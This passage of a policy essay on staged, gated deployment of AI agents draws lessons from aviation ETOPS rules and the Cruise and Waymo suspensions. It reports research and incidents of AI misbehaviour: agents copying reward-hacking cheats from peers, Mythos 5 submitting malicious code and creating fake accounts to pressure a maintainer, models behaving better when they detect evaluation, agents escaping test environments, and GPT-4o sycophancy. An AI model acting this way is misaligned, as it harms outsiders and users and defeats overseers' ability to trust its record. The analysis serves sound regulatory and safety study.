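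Outsiders may not be able to see the evidence behind these measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data about the company's progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, understandably wanting to avoid helping other developers. Unless a regulator could see such data without having to publish it, customers would have to trust the developer's own judgement that a new model was only slightly better.

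### Waiting before internal use

A new model can cause harm before any customer uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) therefore recommended testing models for dangerous abilities earlier in development. In November 2026, annawang proposed a minimum wait, starting at 10 days, that would apply to *checkpoints*, copies of a model that a developer saves during training.

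The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. This would prevent a developer from avoiding the rule through small capability increases. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would face a penalty, although annawang does not specify the amount.

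The proposal needs to define "substantially", and it has the same problems with loss and capability scores. But the digital fingerprint developers would file with an auditor would be useful in any scheme. It changes whenever the model's weights change, so an auditor could use it to confirm which version produced which part of a service record.

Ten days is short compared with current testing practice. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes an EU code of practice under which at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of them on active evaluation. annawang expects testers to need more time as models improve, because problems involving memory, long tasks or many agents working together take longer to appear.

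In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a much longer delay. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow the process in which AI systems help build better ones, and postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

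In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a wait between these two, initially 60 to 90 days, for models with significantly greater capabilities (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. The table shows how far METR's time horizon would rise during each wait if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Wait | Source of the proposal | Rise in the time horizon meanwhile |
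|---|---|---|
| 10 days | annawang's starting point | 7% |
| 14 days | Anthropic's trial | 9% |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei | 46% to 77% |
| Nine months | AI Futures Project | 5.7 times |

Shorter waits may give testers useful time without slowing AI research very much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about one month. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the best model they already had, which would be only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't independently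 confirm each other.

A delay is also hard to verify. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project points out that a company could break the rule on unmonitored computers. An auditor would therefore have to know how the company was using nearly all of its computing power, which the fingerprint of a new model would not reveal.

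None of these waits would produce a service record, because the developer could only test the model during them. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes instead that developers be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. A model would then serve ordinary customers before it helped build its successor. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five AECI points ahead of its best public one between late February and late September 2026.

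Brinton's rule would give regulators evidence from many kinds of use before a model got access to a developer's most sensitive work. The rule would work poorly for a model whose main danger is helping criminals, since criminals would get access at the same time as everyone else. A developer could release such a model to a small group of outside customers first, though they would probably reveal fewer faults than the public would.

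### The cost of making new versions wait

Delays can keep users exposed to faults that a developer already knows how to fix. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), the summary of a conference talk by two Netflix employees, warns that when a company stops all software updates, bugs remain and security patches are delayed. When the freeze ends, the accumulated changes are released together, so if one causes a new failure, engineers have more possible causes to investigate.

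Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could let a developer use one named checkpoint early to respond to a particular emergency, such as a model already causing damage. Another body would then confirm or revoke the permission. This exception would cover urgent repairs, but not the many ordinary ones that would each prevent a little harm.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a version of a nine-month rule that allows either an old model or a new one that is no more capable than the models of nine months ago. A developer could then retrain an old model to be safer and use it immediately. If the rule were based only on age, the safer model would have to wait nine months while employees kept using the faulty one.

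Delaying public release can also widen the gap between the models a developer has and those everyone else has seen. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites Anthropic's Mythos, which employees began using in February 2026 and which was still not public four months later. During a delay, the developer can use the model to build a better one, while outside researchers and governments have less chance to prepare. The essay therefore recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows internal use and development.

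Long stages can also make capability jumps larger. At the current pace, a customer that changed models every three months would see the time horizon grow about 1.8 times with each of the year's four changes. A customer that kept one model for the whole year would face a single tenfold increase, and the old model's record would be a much weaker guide to the new one. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring more tasks in less time if the model is widely used and its main faults appear quickly, but this would not work for harms that are slow to appear.

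## Whether good conduct at one stage predicts the next

A gate between stages can also fail when the model stays the same. The objection to staged deployment is that an AI agent with more money, access or independence gets different work, and different people try to cheat it, so its record covers only the earlier work. This is less of a problem for an aircraft engine, which does much the same work whether the nearest airport is two hours away or three.

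Aviation has a mild form of this problem, because the shutdown rate does not cover some hazards, such as cargo fires. An AI regulator would face many more hazards that the service record does not cover.

### The same agent with harder work

Suppose the refund agent causes 2 incidents per 10,000 simple claims and 40 per 10,000 complicated ones, such as a half-used bundle returned without its box. If complicated claims make up 2% of refunds under 20 dollars, the agent's overall rate is about 2.8 per 10,000, which is within the retailer's limit of 5. If complicated claims make up half the refunds at the 500-dollar stage, the overall rate rises to 21, even though the agent's rate for each kind of claim hasn't changed.

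The retailer could allow for this by counting the two kinds of request separately and calculating the expected rate for the new mix. But only 800 of 40,000 small requests would be complicated. Three incidents among those 800 would put the 95% upper bound for complicated requests at about 97 per 10,000, which is too imprecise to be much use. The retailer would have no record at all for a type of request that never appears below 20 dollars.

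The carry-over method for changed systems also applies when an agent moves to the next stage, but the assessor would have to supply the probability that the agent fails no more often there than at the current stage. That probability limits how much confidence even a very long clean record can give, so the regulator needs separate evidence about how an agent's behaviour changes with its permissions.

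### Agents that see one another's work

A retailer that does well with one agent will probably want to run many, and may let them read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads among agents that do so. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

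Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. With the same model and the same rule against cheating, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

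Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copies of a model already tend to fail on the same inputs, and here one copy's failure also made the others more likely to fail.

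The number of agents mattered little by itself. When the team's record was empty, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. A regulator should therefore treat a shared record as a new permission, even if the retailer runs no more copies than before.

Catching the cheats was only a partial remedy. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

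Not every model behaved like this. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even the Luna networks always followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results show that a good solo record can fail to carry over to a team, but they don't show how often this happens in real workplaces.

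Teams can also do worse without anyone cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one job, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

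The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, or 16 to 17 more missed cases in a test group with 28 sepsis patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 points and 1 point for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they noticed it. These differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap in a second job, where the agents built software to recommend news articles.

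Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. On the sepsis job, this brought the teams' results back into the range of those from single agents. A regulator could require both measures at any stage that lets agents work in teams, though the evidence covers only Claude models and jobs in which safety conflicts with a business goal.

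### The UK institute's July test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

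Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own hacking exercises, which a configuration error had connected to the internet. It acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It searched about 481 million other transcripts and found nothing comparable, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. If that is right, even a long and excellent record in ordinary work would not have predicted how the same model behaves in a hacking exercise.

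Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident with a simulated internet. They restarted Mythos 5 just before the attack and added information showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, when asked directly, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even after 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. A regulator therefore can't rely on a model's answers about what it should do to predict how it will act at the next stage.

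The researchers then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
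| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it ran into obstacles. Wider permissions remove obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might well behave worse with more access, yet a gate that counted only deliveries would treat the two models alike. The classification of reasons is rough, since a model often gives several, but the difference between the models is a good argument for recording why an agent stopped as well as whether it did.

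Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often. OpenAI's newer models attacked more often, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already found that increase between Astra and its predecessors.

The Claude models improved, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

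A model's written reasoning may also understate how often it suspects it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining the model's internal activity found this suspicion in about 29% of Mythos Preview's test transcripts, though the written reasoning didn't mention it.

Results also vary between tests. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's table. The two organisations counted different actions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a regulator that saw only one of them could judge the same model very differently depending on which it saw.

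### Why recognising an assessment weakens a record

AISI calls evaluation awareness an important limitation of its work, because a model that recognises an evaluation may change its behaviour. The same problem can affect a service record if the agent behaves differently when it detects close supervision.

Suppose the refund agent causes no incidents when it notices signs that a person is checking its work, and 20 incidents per 10,000 requests when it doesn't. At the 20-dollar stage, it notices such signs in 85% of requests, so its recorded rate is 3 incidents per 10,000. At the next stage, it notices them in only 10% of requests, and the rate rises to 18.

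Collecting more evidence at the first stage would not help. Four million requests would establish the 3 per 10,000 very precisely, but the 18 would still be unexpected. The statistical bounds assume that future use resembles past use, but passing the gate removes the supervision that the good behaviour depended on.

The agent may do this without planning to, having learned in training to act more carefully in situations that look like tests. A system with its own aims would be more worrying, because it would have a reason to behave well until it received wider permission, and a probationary scheme would reward that. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, so those incidents are not evidence of such strategic behaviour.

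### More users bring more attackers

In March 2016, Microsoft released its chatbot Tay to the public on Twitter. It had already tested Tay with varied groups of users, and its similar chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China. Within a day, some Twitter users had got Tay to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness that the company had overlooked.

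Tay was far cruder than today's models, but that had little to do with why its earlier record didn't predict its behavior in public. People in a company's trial have little reason to attack the system, while attackers have something to gain once it has a large public audience. The refund agent would face the same change if people learned that it could pay out 500 dollars without approval.

### Evidence from ordinary use

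Supporters of staged deployment can reply that a model is less likely to think it is being tested in ordinary use than in an evaluation. The refund agent's real customers send muddled messages and odd requests that no tester would have invented. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, almost never reasoned about being graded when OpenAI replayed real conversations.

But a model can also mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models claim to be in a simulation even in deployment. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. If a model takes more risks when it believes nothing is real, the realism of ordinary use does not guarantee good behaviour.

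It can also be obvious to an agent that its work is real but supervised. The retailer could make the early and later stages look more alike by holding every payment for a day while an employee reviews it, and giving the agent the same response whether or not anyone has looked. Such a stage, like the second one in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, produces complete evidence with fewer signs of supervision. However, the 20-dollar limit would still distinguish the early stage from the later one, and the retailer might overlook other signs.

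### One permission at a time

A regulator can also make each step smaller, for example by having the retailer raise the payment limit before it reduces the checks. This makes the cause of any rise in incidents easier to find and limits the risk at each step.

The drawback is time. Raising the limit from 20 to 500 dollars by roughly doubling it each time takes five steps, and reducing the checks adds a sixth. If the retailer again needs four months to build each record, the sequence would take two years, and new versions of the model would probably interrupt it several times.

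A change that looks small can also have a large effect. Vaid traced the cheating in the first round of the team experiments to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record without it. A regulator would probably have treated the sentence as a clarification, and a scheme that reviews reworded instructions only lightly might have let it through.

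Attackers may also respond suddenly. If a convincing forged receipt costs a fraudster 60 dollars in time and materials, raising the limit from 20 to 40 dollars will attract almost nobody. Raising it again to 80 could make the fraud profitable, and the clean record at 40 dollars would not have predicted the change.

Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that only reads customers' messages may be safe, and so may one that only edits their accounts, but an agent that does both could let a deceptive message change someone's account. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, too many for a regulator to give each its own stage, so it would have to choose the most worrying combinations in advance.

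### A supervised sample of the next stage

The retailer can test the agent on some of the harder work before the gate. During the 20-dollar stage, the agent could also recommend decisions on a random sample of larger refunds, while employees still make every payment. This would cost little extra, because employees already handle those refunds. If the sample contained 6,000 claims and the agent caused no incidents, the 95% upper bound on its incident rate would be 5 per 10,000. At 1,500 larger claims a month, the sample would not delay the gate, because it would take four months, the same as the main record.

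Sampling is the best answer to the problem of harder claims, but the sample has to include every important kind of work. Srinivasan and colleagues found that performance in one job can be a poor guide to performance in another. Of the five models, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between a team and a single agent in the news job (3 percentage points) and the largest in the sepsis job (59 points). A regulator that had sampled only the news job would have considered it the safest model to use in a team.

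In the sample, the agent also does the new work under the old supervision. Fraudsters may not try the larger claims while employees still decide them, and an agent that is careful only under close supervision will do well in the sample. The retailer could learn more by reducing the checks gradually after the gate and watching whether the incident rate rises.

The more the retailer has cut back its checks, the less it would learn. Suppose the true incident rate jumps from 3 to 18 per 10,000 requests under lighter supervision. If the employee checks one decision in ten, 30,000 requests yield 3,000 checks, which would uncover about five incidents on average and almost certainly at least one. If the employee checks one in fifty, there are only 600 checks, with about a one in three chance of finding no incidents.

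## Suspending or withdrawing permission

An AI system that has passed a gate may later perform badly, so a regulator needs a way to return it to an earlier stage. The regulator can end a permission altogether or narrow it, for example by barring a driverless car from freeways but still allowing it on city streets. Narrowing usually disrupts the company and its customers less, so a regulator can do it sooner and on weaker evidence. But it only works if the fault is confined to one part of the system's work and the regulator can trust what the company reports.

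### How the FAA responds to a high shutdown rate

The FAA does not revoke an airline's ETOPS approval just because too many of its engines have shut down. It responds in steps:

1. After every shutdown, the airline investigates the cause and reports any corrective action to the FAA.
2. If the airline's rate passes a trigger set slightly above the limit for the world fleet, the airline reviews its whole ETOPS programme.
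3. If further shutdowns suggest that the airline's corrective actions are not enough, the FAA considers taking action itself.
4. If the FAA finds a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's programme, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline has corrected the problem.

One reason for this patience is that a single chance shutdown can put a small fleet over the limit for a year. The airline may also have been unable to prevent the shutdown if the manufacturer had not yet warned anyone about the fault. Because the rate covers the past 12 months, it can stay high long after a successful repair, so an automatic rule could take away the routes of an airline that had already solved the problem.

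The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, asked how far above the limit a rate would have to be before the FAA acted, and what would happen then. The FAA clarified which rates apply to manufacturers and which one triggers an airline's review, but did not name a rate at which an airline would lose its approval. Without such a rate, the FAA can judge each case by its cause, but a reluctant regulator could also keep asking for more investigations instead of acting.

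The FAA is stricter about the world fleet than about individual airlines. This makes statistical sense, because a high shutdown rate across the world fleet is much less likely to be bad luck than a high rate at one small airline. The engine maker General Electric pointed to FAA guidance under which fewer than 2 shutdowns in 10,000 flights is not an unsafe condition. For two-hour flights, that is 0.1 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, five times the limit for 180-minute routes. The FAA replied that the guidance was only advisory. The FAA can treat a high rate as unsafe even when no single cause of the shutdowns is unsafe, and can order several repairs at once.

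The FAA can investigate before imposing restrictions because an aircraft with one engine stopped can normally still land. An AI agent with a fault may repeat it thousands of times during an investigation, so it makes more sense to restrict the agent immediately and investigate afterwards. The retailer's withdrawal rule does this by returning the refund agent to the 20-dollar stage after three wrong payments above 200 dollars in a month.

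Such a rule will sometimes restrict a good agent. Suppose the agent averages one such payment every two months. The chance of three or more in any one month is only 1.4%, but the chance of at least one such month in a year is about 16%. That is acceptable if the retailer restores the higher limit as soon as it has ruled out a common cause. If the agent had to build a new record each time, the manager would soon be tempted to ignore the rule.

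### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), the car had not detected that she was there.

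Cruise met officials from the California DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the officials saw a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13.

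On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit because the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the omission had made it harder to judge quickly whether the vehicles were safe. The suspension took effect immediately, and a request for a hearing would not have delayed it.

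A companion order from California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing. The crash had happened under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might respond the same way. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspensions, which would last until Cruise met the department's requirements. Cruise then grounded its entire driverless fleet, as Fortune (2023) reported.

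The DMV could make this decision without an incident rate because one crash had revealed a weakness that could matter on any street. More driving without a similar crash would have offered little reassurance, since cars rarely hit someone and trap them underneath.

Withholding the information also strengthened the case for a full suspension. Cruise's reports were part of the evidence that its cars were safe, and the DMV now had reason to doubt those reports. If Cruise had left out the worst part of this crash, it might also have left details out of its reports on other crashes.

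Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge over its report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. Its staff had tried to show NHTSA the full video, but a technical fault stopped the part showing the dragging from playing, and they gave NHTSA a copy the same day. But Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and the company did not correct this in a second report ten days after the crash. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and run a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case if it kept to the terms for three years.

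Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver in California, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and kept the technology to use for driver assistance in its own cars. A formally temporary suspension can therefore end a business, which gives regulators a reason to hesitate before imposing one.

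The DMV had hesitated to suspend Cruise's permit two months earlier, in August 2023, when Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could legally only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. According to the California Assembly paper, the DMV had taken action against only two companies by June 2026, Cruise and Pony.ai. Pony.ai lost its driverless permit after a car hit a road divider in 2021, a crash that investigators traced to a software rounding error. It got permission to drive again by late 2022, but only with a safety driver.

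### Waymo, November 2026

The DMV's April 2026 rules gave it new powers to limit where and when a company's cars operate, and how many. It used these powers against Waymo in November.

Waymo's cars had already had trouble with roadworks on freeways. In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It stopped using freeways, updated its software and resumed freeway driving in late July.

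On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway.

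Waymo said the construction-zone incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV still concluded that the company's freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering places where people were working. In effect, it treated entering a construction zone as a precursor to hitting a worker. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV also cited the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed similar incidents on May 18. This reasoning is close to the FAA's standard, under which further failures after a repair are evidence that the repair did not work. Three cars also made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests a common cause.

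Waymo's robotaxi service continued on city streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week nationwide, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are likely to meet.

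Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its low injury rate was not a good argument against the freeway ban. By the same logic, the freeway incidents were only weak evidence against its service on city streets, but they still counted because the same software drives on both and cities have roadworks too.

| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet | Three cars entered a construction closure, and another tried to pass police |
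| Information | The DMV waited ten days for the full video | The DMV's statement does not accuse Waymo of withholding anything |
| What had to stop | All driverless service and testing | Driverless service and testing on freeways |
| What could continue | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless service on other streets |
| Condition for return | Correct the deficiencies to the DMV's satisfaction | Show that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles |

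If the DMV had had its present powers in August 2023, it could have ordered Cruise to halve its fleet. After the October crash, a smaller fleet or shorter hours would still have left cars with the same dangerous behaviour on the road. Requiring a safety driver would have addressed that behaviour, and the suspensions had almost the same effect because Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

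### OpenAI reverses an update

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model then used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, apparently without any order from a regulator. The update, released on April 25, was meant to improve the model's personality, but the new version flattered users too much. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also made the model validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company recognised that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or relied on the model emotionally.

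OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28. By the next day, it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours, according to The Decoder (2025). This was easier than most withdrawals because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the earlier version, and because few customers could have come to depend on a three-day-old update.

The case also suggests that user ratings may be a poor basis for deciding when to withdraw a model. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to giving too much weight in training to users' "thumbs up" ratings. Users may rate a flattering model highly, so a withdrawal rule based on their ratings might have left the update in place.

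### Why withdrawal is harder for AI

A model becomes harder to remove the longer customers use it. Suppose the refund agent handles 7,500 requests a month and an employee needs five minutes for each. If the retailer had to switch the agent off, it would need 625 hours of staff time a month, or about four full-time employees, and it may have already let those employees go. Users can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so much that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

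ETOPS has a partial remedy for dependence. An airline cannot send a twin-engine aircraft on a long route unless there is an airport where it could divert. A regulator could similarly require a company to show, before each gate, how it would manage if it lost the new permission. The retailer might keep enough trained staff to handle urgent refunds and practice working without the agent for a day every few months.

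Going back to the previous version can also make some things worse. On OpenAI's forecasts, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 would have reduced forbidden sexual content but increased unacceptable replies about mental health. An old version may still have security flaws that the new one fixed. A regulator should therefore compare the two versions before ordering a rollback, unless the new one is causing harm so quickly that there is no time.

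Withdrawing a model with downloadable weights is mostly impossible. Anyone who has copied the weights can keep running the model, change it and pass it on. A regulator could order the developer to stop distributing the model and forbid companies to use it. This would probably stop most businesses, but not a criminal with a copy on a private computer. The developer also cannot count incidents involving copies it does not run, so it may not learn of a reason to withdraw the model.

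Publishing the weights therefore has to be the last stage, and the evidence must be strong enough to justify every use that could follow. A developer could first offer the model from its own servers and publish the weights only once the model has a good service record. But that record would come from a model with its safeguards in place, and people who download the weights can often remove those safeguards. To assess the risk of the most dangerous misuse, the developer would also need to test what the model can do without them.

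### Who can order a model off the market

According to The Next Web, the European Commission has had the power since August 2, 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

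These cases may fall outside the Commission's power, because it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers such tests or models that stay inside a company. Keeping a model off the market also does little if it was never on sale, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. To reduce the risk from that model, the Commission would have to restrict how OpenAI uses it internally.

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI models. The executive order of June 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no licence that the government could revoke. The government can still use laws written for other purposes, as it did that month when export controls forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. But export controls are a clumsy response to a poor service record, because they are designed to control who gets a technology rather than how reliably it works.

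States have some power too. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, and its attorney general can ask a court to act, as in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. But a court could take years to decide, whereas the DMV barred Waymo from freeways within a week of the first November incident. No US regulator can similarly restrict how a general-purpose model is used, for example by barring agents from editing production software until their developer fixes a fault.

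### Penalties and the incentive to hide incidents

If a company can lose its permission because of incidents it reports, it has a reason not to report them. Suppose reporting an incident would lead to a restriction that costs the company $10 million, and an unreported incident has a one in five chance of being discovered. If discovery led only to the same restriction, hiding the incident would cost $2 million on average. The extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million for reporting to be cheaper. Cruise's criminal fine was $500,000, although losing its permits cost it far more.

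Higher penalties for concealment would help, but they don't encourage a company to look for incidents, because a developer that never searches its logs has nothing to conceal. The FAA reduces this problem by promising not to revoke an approval over the shutdown rate alone. An airline that reports one more shutdown knows that the FAA will first ask about the cause.

Aviation also protects the people who report. In 1975, the FAA invited pilots and others to describe safety problems without fear of punishment, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. So the next year NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details before sharing information from the reports. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation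 within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out about it another way. The FAA makes a similar offer to airlines that disclose a violation before the agency discovers it and then fix the problem.

This is only a partial answer for AI. Voluntary reports cannot supply an incident rate, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Airlines must still report every engine shutdown, which is hard to hide from the crew and mechanics. Many AI incidents leave traces only in a developer's own logs, so an auditor would have to search those logs independently to get a trustworthy count. Protected reports would be more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to count, such as the unauthorised messages one OpenAI team noticed weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

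Protection for honest reporting should cover fines and dismissal, but it should not guarantee that the system keeps its permission. If an honest report reveals a serious hazard, the regulator still has to restrict the system, though it could promise a faster review to a company that reported the problem itself. Even if Cruise had described the dragging to the DMV on October 3, it would probably have lost its driverless permits for a time, because the car's behaviour was itself a ground for suspension. But the DMV would have had ten more days to find out what was wrong with the other cars.
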